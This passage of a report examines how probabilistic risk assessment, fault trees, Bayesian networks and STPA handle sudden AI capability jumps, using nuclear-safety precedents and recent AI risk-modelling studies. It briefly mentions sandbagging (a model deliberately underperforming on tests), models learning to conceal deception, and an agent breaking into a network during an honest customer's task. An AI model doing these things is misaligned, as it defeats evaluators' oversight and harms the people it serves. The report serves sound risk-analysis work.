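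Analysts normally look for weak points with a sensitivity analysis, changing the numbers in the tree to see how much the result changes. This can't reveal N, because N isn't in the old tree. A cautious analyst might multiply K by ten and get a total of 0.006, which is safely above the true total, but the filter would still account for five-sixths of it. A missing event can overturn the ranking of the safeguards, which a wrong value for K does not affect.

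A new ability can also turn previously harmless events into a dangerous combination. If a tree has 100 basic events, adding one more creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Most of these combinations will be irrelevant, but analysts still have to check them.

The NRC manual *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the omissions from a reactor's risk assessment into those analysts know about and those nobody has recognised. For a known omission, such as earthquakes at a plant with no earthquake study, the analyst can assume something close to the worst case and check whether the result is still acceptable. Analysts can't do this for unrecognised omissions, so the manual relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

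An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a safety margin is a restriction that works whatever the model can do. For example, running the model on computers with no outside connection would prevent N even if nobody had thought of N, but it would also remove much of what customers pay for.

The alternative is to search harder for what is missing. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique in which engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of an industrial process. "More flow" in a pipe raises a manageable set of questions, but the questions raised by "more ability" in a general-purpose model have no obvious end. Ziosi and colleagues think frontier AI can strain such techniques because engineers developed them for bounded systems.

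### Probabilities that go out of date

An NRC guide for analysts at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant describes the probabilities in a fault tree as "known, or easily computed". The probability of K does not stay known or easy to compute for long. For example, Claude Mythos Preview produced far more working Firefox exploits than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

This kind of error is limited in size. K can't exceed 1, so a value of 0.01 is at most 100 times too low, and because K appears in both cut sets, the total is also at most 100 times too low. The analyst can find this limit in advance by setting K to 1. Leaving an event out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and there is no limit on the factor by which that can be too low.

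The probabilities for safeguards also go out of date, because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model that detects phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing things like passwords. An attacker whose first 100 messages fail will use those failures to design the next one. If each message has a 0.1% chance of getting through, 100 messages give a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the attacker starts at 0.1% but doubles the rate after every 25 messages, the chance is 31%.

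Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop for 22 experts on AI risk modelling, criticise most current risk models for showing one attack against one fixed defence at a single moment. Modellers could build in change over time, for example with rules for how defenders respond, but each rule adds more numbers to estimate. Analysts could instead keep the tree simple and revise it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. An easy precaution is to give every probability an expiry date, such as the release of the next AI model, so that nobody keeps using it by default.

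### One cause behind every step

The largest numerical errors come from multiplication. Take a harmful task with five steps, all of which the model has to complete. The developer doesn't know how its next model will turn out. With probability 0.9 the model will be weak and succeed at each step 10% of the time. With probability 0.1 it will be strong and succeed at each step 80% of the time. The average success rate per step is

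0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

An analyst who treats the steps as independent multiplies five of these averages and gets 0.17⁵, or about 0.00014, which is one in 7,000. The correct method is to calculate the chance of completing the whole task for each kind of model, and only then take the average:

0.9 × 0.1⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.033

That is about one in 30, some 230 times higher.

The analyst had the right average for every step. Nor does success at one step help with the next, since a given model's chance at each step is fixed. The error arises because one unknown fact, whether the model is strong, affects all five steps at once. Multiplying the averages treats the model as if it might be strong at step one, weak at step two and strong again at step three. The longer the task, the worse the error:

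| Steps | Product of the averages | True average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0049 | 0.052 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.00014 | 0.033 | 230 |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.011 | 530,000 |
| 15 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0035 | 1.2 billion |

Nuclear engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation, and it is why they use a shared draw when the estimates for two pumps come from the same data. If X is an uncertain probability and E is the average, then E(Xⁿ) is greater than E(X)ⁿ. Drouin and colleagues give a two-valve example in which ignoring the correlation makes the estimated chance of a double failure 2.7 times too low. They warn that the error is especially large when a cut set has more than two correlated events or when the uncertainty about each is wide. Both conditions hold for a long task given to a model that doesn't exist yet, because the task has many correlated steps and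 the probability of each is very uncertain.

The analyst may never see the underestimated scenario, because risk software discards cut sets below a chosen limit. Drouin and colleagues point out that it can wrongly discard correlated ones. Their example uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per year. If an analyst applied a limit of 10⁻⁹ to the 15-step task, the software would delete it, although the true chance is about one in 280.

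The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, met a version of this problem in the 1960s. According to an NRC history of the Reactor Safety Study, *WASH-1400*, a contractor working on an earlier study for the commission put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The commission, which never published that study, recognised that these figures were absurdly optimistic and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

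Some direct evidence suggests that AI abilities rise together. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared scores on a coding benchmark and a graduate-level science benchmark for 34 models from ten developers and found a correlation of 0.72. For developers with at least four models, the correlation within each developer's own models was above 0.87. Much of this may be because newer models are better at everything, but that general improvement is the shared cause that matters to a risk analyst. The benchmarks are not steps in an attack, so the figures don't show how strongly such steps depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues expect at least one pair of steps to be closely linked, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

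It is often easier to include the shared cause in the analysis, as an analyst does with a power supply that serves two pumps, than to estimate the correlation between every pair of steps. The number of pairs grows quickly, and Jackson and colleagues count ten for five parameters and 45 for ten. With the shared cause included, the five-step example needs only three numbers, which are the chance of a strong model and the success rate per step for each kind of model.

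Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this purpose. In these diagrams, arrows show which events affect the probabilities of others, so "strong model" would have an arrow to each of the five steps. When the analyst can't identify the cause, Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, which are functions that describe how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. Jackson and colleagues caution that the extra parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

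Once the fault tree includes the shared cause, the estimate depends almost entirely on the chance that the next model is strong. If that chance is 5% instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 0.016, and if it is 20%, the estimate rises to 0.066. The analyst should also report the two success rates behind this average, which are one in 100,000 attempts for a weak model and about one in three for a strong one.

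A step that doesn't depend on the model reduces risk more than a fault tree that assumes independence would show. Suppose one of the five steps requires a person to do something that succeeds 10% of the time, whichever model the developer ends up with. Replacing a model-dependent step with this one cuts the risk eightfold, from 0.033 to 0.004, because its success rate stays at 10% even when the other four steps become easy. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate only a 1.7-fold reduction.

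Correlation between steps also makes testing more informative. If the model succeeds once at step one, the chance that it is strong rises from 10% to 47%. A further success at step two raises it to 88%. A developer could therefore learn a lot about the dangerous steps by testing harmless ones, provided they all depend on the same ability.

### A system that keeps changing

Using more computation to answer can change a model's relative strengths as well as improve its abilities. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two settings that differ only in how much computation it uses to answer. Its science score, measured relative to what its coding score would usually predict, was 7.8 points higher at the higher setting. This is only one comparison, but it shows that "GPT-5.4" does not refer to one fixed system.

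The number of systems to analyse grows quickly. If a developer offers three reasoning settings, four sets of tools and an optional memory, customers can choose among 24 combinations, and K could be different in each. The developer can analyse the most capable combination and repeat the analysis whenever it adds an option, but it can't do this for whatever customers build around the model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers' safety frameworks focus mainly on what a model can do and less on how people access it and what they connect it to.

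In the three-event tree, this matters most for theft. A criminal who uses the developer's service is limited to the settings the developer allows, while one who steals the parameters can train the model further and give it any tools. K should therefore be higher in K·W than in K·F. If K is 0.05 for the thief and 0.01 for the criminal using the service, each cut set contributes 0.0005. Security is then as important as the filter, whereas in the original tree the filter was five times as important.

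### Data from the previous model

Before training, the best data about K come from earlier models, which by definition lacked the ability. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote about AI for MIRI calls predicting capabilities before development "borderline impossible". That claim is too strong for abilities that have a test, as the successful forecast of a model's mathematics score shows, but it is reasonable for abilities that don't.

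The data on safeguards are hardly better. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are new and some have no sustained record in real use. The filter's 0.05 would therefore be partly a guess. AI incident databases don't solve this, because they depend largely on voluntary reports and may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity, relative to those that were most likely or most serious.

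Even the risk without AI is becoming harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals adopt AI in ways investigators can't see, nobody will have reliable data on unaided attacks for comparison. Developers often avoid the problem by comparing each new model with the one before. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual rise in the overall risk. If each of five releases raises the risk by 20%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.5.

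Poor data can make the estimate too high or too low, so it should be given as a wide range. If F could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, the total in the three-event tree could be from 0.00015 to about 0.005. Expert judgement can narrow such a range when experts have relevant experience. Lewis and colleagues defended its use in the Reactor Safety Study on these grounds. They thought it could lead to really major errors only where there was no experience at all, such as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Experts often have no experience with a new AI capability either.

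For such cases, they advised using the tree to work out how accidents could unfold and stating the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything except upper and lower bounds. For AI, some of the missing numbers could come from uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. A sensitivity analysis can show which numbers are worth measuring this way. As Jackson and colleagues observe, an error in a parameter matters less if large changes to it barely affect the result.

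### Switching the capability on

If an analyst can name a capability but has no idea how likely it is, a fault tree can still help. Fault-tree notation includes a house event, named after the shape of its symbol, which the analyst sets to either true or false. Setting K to true in the three-event tree gives

T = F + W = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06

This figure is 100 times the earlier total, and it doesn't depend on the probability of K, which was the hardest number to find. It is also more practical, because it measures how well protected the developer would be if the next model turned out to have this ability.

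The new cut sets are also shorter, because an attack that used to require both K and a failed safeguard now requires only one failed safeguard. A perfect filter would reduce the risk to 0.01, compared with 0.05 for perfect security. The developer can therefore decide before training to improve the filter first, and can set a level of protection required for release.

Importance measures do something similar for every event in a tree. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total would grow if the event were certain. For the original tree, with K at 0.01, they are:

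| Event | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable (K) | 100% | 100 |
| Filter fails (F) | 83% | 17 |
| Theft succeeds (W) | 17% | 17 |

Theft has a much lower Fussell-Vesely importance than filter failure because it is less likely. The two have the same risk achievement worth, since either alone would let an attacker use a capable model. Risk achievement worth is the more useful guide to sudden capabilities, because the worry is that an unlikely event will abruptly become certain. A large tree may contain dozens of possible capabilities, and this measure shows which ones would do the most damage if they appeared.

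Ordinary fault trees ignore timing. Dynamic fault trees add gates whose output depends on the order of events, and gates that let one event trigger several others. Order matters, for example, if a developer needs nine months to build a better filter and a capability will arrive within a year, with every date equally likely. The capability then has a 75% chance of arriving first. A gate that triggers several events could represent the five-step task, with "strong model" making every step easier at once.

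The conditional total of 0.06 doesn't measure how likely the capability is to appear, so a developer can't use it alone to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. The switch also treats the capability as either present or absent, whereas a real model might succeed at the attack 5% or 50% of the time. An analyst can define several levels of ability, but each requires its own calculation.

The other probabilities may change when K becomes true. A model that can plan a cyberattack may also help its user word requests so that the filter misses them. If F rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the conditional total is about 0.41, nearly seven times the figure from switching K alone. F could also fall, because the developer may use the better model to build a better filter. The analyst therefore needs a second set of numbers for the case in which the capability exists. With ten capabilities that can each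 be present or absent, there are 1,024 cases to cover.

Finally, every switch needs a name. The analyst could set K to true and recalculate everything else perfectly, and N would still be missing.

### Reactors had unlisted failures too

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can reply that reactor studies were never complete either, yet engineers learned a great deal from them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that the studies assumed that ageing does no damage and that pressure vessels could not fail, even though brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. Drouin and colleagues, writing for the regulator, concede that risk assessments typically leave out ageing and organisational problems.

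But the omissions seem to have mattered less than critics feared. Lewis and colleagues called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Three years after the Reactor Safety Study, nobody had identified an omitted accident sequence that met this standard. Nor had anyone recognised a warning sign of an unlisted major accident, except possibly a fire at Browns Ferry. Some of the reviewers concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most.

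Robert Budnitz, one of those reviewers, judged the study even more favourably 40 years after it was done. He said that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz had a stake in the method, having later directed the NRC's research office, but he had also signed the critical review of 1978. According to the NRC's history, the study also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger. The agency did not issue a rule on it until 1988, more than a decade later.

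This record is good evidence that an incomplete fault tree can be useful, but it comes from machines that changed slowly. Operators ran similar reactors for decades, so there was time for smaller incidents to reveal a serious failure that the tree had left out. Lewis and colleagues could draw on several hundred reactor-years of experience, or a few million hours. A popular AI model may accumulate that much use in a day, which should expose common faults quickly. That use is much less likely to expose an ability that only a skilled attacker would look for, and the experience has to be built up again for the next model.

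The engineer who wrote for MIRI is more pessimistic and thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI. The engineer still finds some of its concepts useful, such as the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre but doesn't discover a flat spare until it is needed. The engineer fears that training a model to pass deception tests could teach it to conceal deception better, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. An untested ability is similarly hidden, and no probability in the tree will reflect it.

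The engineer also asks developers to estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after all their precautions. This is less ambitious than a complete tree, but as far as the engineer knew, no major developer had published anything like it. Risk assessors who deal with hundreds of risks often round each probability to the nearest power of ten. At that level of precision, the error in the two-valve example would hardly matter, but the error in the five-step task would still be serious.

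Jackson and colleagues take a position between Budnitz and the engineer. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, their workshop participants suggested treating many current AI risk models as lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe, but it can still help a developer choose between safeguards. The same safeguard may reduce expected damage the most in two risk models, even if their estimates of that damage differ.

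That agreement is reassuring only if both models include the main routes to harm. Two analysts whose estimates of K differ by a factor of ten could both recommend a better filter, and both would be wrong if most of the risk came from N. For reactors, decades of operation provided evidence that the studies had found the main routes. A developer that releases a new model every few months has to choose its safeguards before it has any comparable evidence.

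## How has probabilistic risk assessment been adapted to AI?

Researchers have published two detailed methods for applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. One covers a wide range of harms with rough estimates, and the other covers a few kinds of attack with much finer estimates. Both can handle, within limits, an ability that analysts have listed but aren't sure a model will have. Neither method assigns a probability to an ability that nobody has listed, though the first gives analysts a better chance of thinking of it.

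### Going through a system aspect by aspect

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe the broader method, PRA for AI, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* and supply it as a spreadsheet. They chose breadth over depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work through about 60 "aspects" of an AI system under four headings. Capabilities include planning and autonomy. Domain knowledge covers dangerous fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Affordances are what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools or running at high speed. Impact domains are what can be harmed, from a person's health to a whole ecosystem.

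For each aspect, assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. This resembles switching on a house event in a fault tree. To help assessors, the spreadsheet describes nine levels of each ability, the highest well beyond what humans can do.

Assessors then trace pathways forward from capabilities and backward from harms. They might use an event tree to follow advanced reasoning through a successful hack to the failure of a power grid, or a fault tree to work out which abilities mass manipulation of the public would require. The backward search is especially useful for capabilities that appear suddenly, because it doesn't depend on what current models can do. An assessor who starts from "an intruder damages a company's network" could arrive at an AI agent that breaks in unprompted,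 even if no model has ever done so.

Changing one aspect at a time has a drawback, because larger models tend to improve at many things at once. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors look at pairs of aspects too. For ordinary assessments, they recommend comparing ten groups of aspects, which makes 45 pairs, rather than all the individual aspects, which would make about 1,800. For combinations of three or more, they advise assessors to catalogue known and imagined threats, since nobody could check every combination.

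The researchers class capability jumps as "known unknowns", because past scaling makes it reasonable to expect jumps but not to say exactly what they will be. For such risks they prescribe scenario modelling, simulations and forward-looking threat modelling. An assessor writes a scenario in which the jump has happened, estimates its likelihood and severity, and records the assumptions behind both estimates. The method also includes a set of prompts about how risks spread, one of which, "latent gain of function", covers new abilities that come from scaling. But the version recommended for ordinary assessments leaves these prompts out. The researchers list better ways of allowing for capability jumps in the estimates as future work.

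Wisakanto and colleagues give vaguer guidance on "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody has thought of, and concede that their method can't fully deal with them. They advise assessors to explore possible failures, repeat the assessment and leave an ample buffer, but give no rule for how large the buffer should be.

### Rough bands for likelihood and severity

Assessors don't have to give exact probabilities. They choose a band of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six levels of severity, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million. A table turns each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

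| Likelihood during the period assessed | At least 700 deaths | At least 500 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 |

To estimate the likelihood, assessors break the scenario into steps. In the simplest version there are three:

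P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the scenario is an attack on a power grid that kills at least 700 people within a year. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the next model will be capable of it, a 20% chance that somebody will then try, and a 30% chance that the attempt will kill that many. The result is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003

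or about 1 in 330, which gives a risk level of 5. Any figure from about 2% to 17% for the first factor would have given the same level. The method can therefore cope with a poor forecast of whether the capability will appear. If it does appear, the likelihood rises twentyfold to 6%, but the risk level rises only from 5 to 6. A manager who reads only the risk levels could easily miss how much has changed.

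The lowest band guards against a common mistake. An assessor may be tempted to treat an ability as impossible because no current model has it. But the band that always gives a risk level of 0 is for things like perpetual motion machines, with odds below one in a trillion. At odds of one in 50 million, a global catastrophe still gets a 6. (The table has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.)

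The overall score is the highest risk level of any scenario, so leaving out a scenario changes the score only if that scenario would have been the worst. The disadvantage is that many moderate risks together score no higher than a single one. If ten separate attacks each had the example's 1-in-330 likelihood, the chance of at least one would be around 3%, enough for a 6, but the overall score would still be 5.

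The method therefore works, crudely, for an ability that is listed but uncertain. It also makes a serious attempt to find abilities that are not yet listed, but how well this search works is unknown. In 2025 the spreadsheet was still an early test version, and its developers left it to later studies to measure how consistent assessments are and how many hazards they catch. In their own comparison of assessment methods, they gave PRA a low rating for enforcing objectivity.

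### From a benchmark score to yearly losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present a narrower method that produces actual amounts of harm. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, as do most of Touzet's co-authors. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
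2. Break each scenario into parameters, namely the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these parameters for a world without useful AI, which serves as the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators that show how capable an AI model is. For now these are benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.
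6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Expected yearly losses are the product of the four parameters. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline is $100 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $1.2 million, losses more than triple to about $346 million, although no single parameter has doubled.

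The fifth step is unusual because experts estimate the effect of a level of benchmark performance rather than of a particular model, which would soon be out of date. They suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to produce a curve from benchmark performance to risk. When a new model comes out, analysts can look up its place on the curve without consulting the experts again.

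This works well for a listed ability whose level is uncertain. A developer that can't tell how good its next model will be can spread the probability over several points on the curve and use the simulation to average the results. The experts have also considered the more capable models before anyone has built them.

The weak point is the choice of scenarios. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They remove those that are historically rare or unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. But a capability that appears suddenly could make such an attack realistic. The researchers accept that their selection favours familiar attacks, and think this may be justified over 12 months because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk. However, several new models can be released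 in that time. Keeping the rejected combinations on file and reviewing them at each release would take little effort.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and the best model in the study could solve 55% of them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, and the best score was 12.5%.

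In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was for phishing. Estimated losses were much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single parameter accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important parameter.

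These results rest on very few human experts. Nine of the 43 the researchers invited agreed to take part, and each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the best Cybench score of the models, so it was in effect estimating the danger of its own level of ability.

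In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the parameters are multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts were equally cautious elsewhere, the other eight results are too low.

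In the two scenarios where losses did not rise, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI oddly appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone can lower an average. If an attack normally costs $1 million but one in ten costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who raises the typical cost to $1.5 million but leaves out the rare case will conclude that AI has cut the average damage by about three-quarters.

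The human experts also had lapses. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower than it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The phishing result deserves particular caution because neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people.

### When a model passes the hardest task

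The curve that maps benchmark scores to risk ends at the benchmark's hardest task. A model that barely solves that task and one that finds it trivial get the same score, and therefore the same risk estimate. For example, experts might estimate that a model at the top of the benchmark has a 30% chance of completing one step of an attack, while a later model's true chance is 60%. If two steps depend on that benchmark, the later model's estimated risk is too low by a factor of 4. With four steps, it is too low by a factor of 16. The error would not show in the results, because both models score 100%.

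The method's designers know this, and select only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. But that gap can shrink quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and a newer model reached 55% less than a year and a half later. Switching to a harder benchmark means repeating the expert survey, which can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

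An analyst could extend the curve beyond the hardest task, but experts know least about that range. In the cyber study, human experts' estimates of total risk spread further towards the extremes as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The analyst could instead assume the worst once a model passes the hardest task. This gives an upper limit for a probability, which cannot exceed 100%. The number of attackers and the damage per attack have no such limit, and the experts disagreed most on these parameters.

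The method can assess a listed ability only within the range its benchmark measures. A model's ability can jump beyond that range from one release to the next, which is roughly what happened on many cybersecurity tests with Claude Mythos Preview.

### A hidden node for general capability

Both groups of researchers recommend Bayesian networks, and SaferAI uses a simple one to combine its estimates. Arrows run from the benchmark score to each step of the attack, so a better model makes all the steps easier at once. This avoids much of the error from multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. In later versions, Murray and colleagues want to combine several benchmarks into a measure of general capability, represented by a hidden node that nobody observes directly. Arrows would run from this node to both the attack steps and the test results, so each test result would change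 the estimates for every step.

The hidden node also lets analysts include doubts about the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is strong. A strong model passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a weak one 5%. If the model fails, the chance that it is strong drops to 1.2%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities so badly that a strong model would do no better than a weak one. The same failed test then lowers the chance only to 4%.

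Allowing for poor elicitation has more than tripled the estimated chance that a model is strong, which affects every scenario that depends on a strong model. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about elicitation would outweigh every other parameter if analysts represented it explicitly. They expect the same of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their current network includes neither uncertainty and treats the test results as accurate.

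Before the network can calculate anything, the analyst has to supply a list of events, the possible states of each, the arrows between them and a probability for every combination of causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Analysts can reduce this to five with a "noisy OR" gate, which assumes that each cause acts separately. Jackson and colleagues say the main limits of these networks are the number of parameters, the computing effort and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

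A Bayesian network is the best available tool for abilities the analyst has listed, because it can assign probabilities to several levels of an ability and update them after each test. It shares the fault tree's weakness with abilities the analyst has not listed, since new evidence can only shift probability among the states already entered. If the hidden node has only the states "weak" and "strong", no test result can reveal that the model is something else, because any other state has a probability of zero and evidence cannot raise it.

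A standard way to partly account for missing causes is to add a "leak" to a noisy OR gate, a small probability that the event happens for a reason that isn't in the network. If an attacker can get into a system in two known ways, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 28%. A leak of 5% raises it to 31.6%. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they have not included every path to success, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity.

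A leak would help with an unknown way of carrying out a known step, such as a new method of getting into a network, but not with a new kind of event. The cyber study calculates every loss starting from the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. The calculation therefore leaves out an AI agent that breaks into a network while doing an honest customer's work, because no attacker is involved.

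Broad questions can have a similar effect to a leak, because an expert who estimates how likely a state is to get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues point out that when analysts split that question into specific methods, they inevitably miss some. More detail makes a risk model easier to check and shows which safeguards matter, but it also makes the model more vulnerable to abilities that nobody has listed.

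### Checking the estimates

After their workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues did not pick a best method and found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. This is awkward for developers in Europe, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues also treat coverage, the use of expert judgement and validation as open problems.

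They conclude that current methods can't handle as many interacting variables as covering the full range of AI risks would require. This is one reason to treat many AI risk models as lower bounds, as their participants suggested.

Expert judgement is hard to test because most of the events in question have never happened. In one small check, SaferAI researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch bad numbers about familiar attacks that don't involve AI. It is weak evidence that reviewers could catch bad estimates for models that don't exist yet, because nobody has correct figures to compare them with.

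Risk models can in principle be validated against real events. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, there will be substantially more attacks per attacker in which criminals both lock a victim's files and steal copies. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI models and crime rates are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI ability. The researchers therefore also want to publish predictions before uplift studies and compare them with the results, which would isolate the effect of AI much better.

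Such checks can improve the curve for abilities that somebody has already measured, but evidence of a sudden capability would arrive only after the model did. Jackson and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on institutions that would keep risk models up to date, along with independent evaluation and rules about what developers must disclose and to whom.

### Rules that don't need a probability

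Touzet and colleagues studied the use of risk models in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. In all five fields, analysts estimate the likelihood of most accidents, but for the worst outcomes the operator must also show that the system meets fixed requirements, whatever the estimates are. The researchers argue that AI needs both probability estimates and fixed requirements. International bans on chemical and biological weapons, which Jackson and colleagues cite as a model for AI "red lines", go further and prohibit the weapons outright.

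A fixed requirement helps when a listed ability is uncertain, because nobody has to agree on how likely the ability is. It can also cover an ability that nobody has listed, provided that it limits what can happen and not just what the model can do. American airworthiness rules, for example, do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule for AI would require that no single action by a model could cause a disaster without getting past a separate safeguard. The designer would not need to know in advance what the action might be.

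It is hard to prove that the requirement holds because developers have no blueprint for a neural network. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove. Until such systems exist, most of the guarantees have to come from safeguards outside the model, such as restricted network access. These are easier to inspect, but a model unexpectedly good at hacking might get through them, and they would then fail for the same reason as the other protections.

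## Does STPA cope better with unexpected capabilities?

STPA copes better in one important respect. An analyst can describe the danger of a new capability without knowing what the capability will be, whereas a fault tree needs a named event. The analyst writes down a rule, such as "a model's safeguards must match what it can do", and looks for ways the developer could break it. But the rule only helps if somebody notices the new capability, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely the capability is.

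### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson based STPA on an accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) summarises for engineers. In STAMP, safety is a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a computer program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses each command using its process model, which is its internal representation of the process. An accident happens when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits, and a broken part is one of several possible reasons for this.

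Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to turn off the descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded on the way down, their sensors sent false touchdown signals, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. False signals were normal for sensors this sensitive, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. Thomas (2024) draws the crash as a control loop with the process model "spacecraft is on ground". Turning off the engines would have been the right command if the spacecraft had been on the ground.

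An analyst could have put "software shuts off the engines too early" in a fault tree, but would have struggled to assign it a probability. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software and people don't fail at random. That goes too far, because a program can have a meaningful failure rate when nobody knows which inputs it will meet. But the trigger in the lander's case was an ordinary part of landing, so a failure rate from tests that left it out would have been worthless. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) extends the criticism to standard probabilistic risk assessment, arguing that its assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

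Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that fault trees and similar methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so the claim needs independent support.

One of Leveson's own projects suggests that fault trees may miss many causes more because analysts leave out what they can't quantify than because of the AND and OR gates. In the early 1990s she helped to certify TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The analysts didn't insist on a probability for every event, so their fault tree covered human and software behaviour in detail. Leveson calls it the most complete fault tree she has seen in 35 years, though she believes STPA would have found more.

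### A release decision as a control loop

STPA has four steps, and a developer's decisions about training and releasing a larger model can illustrate all of them.

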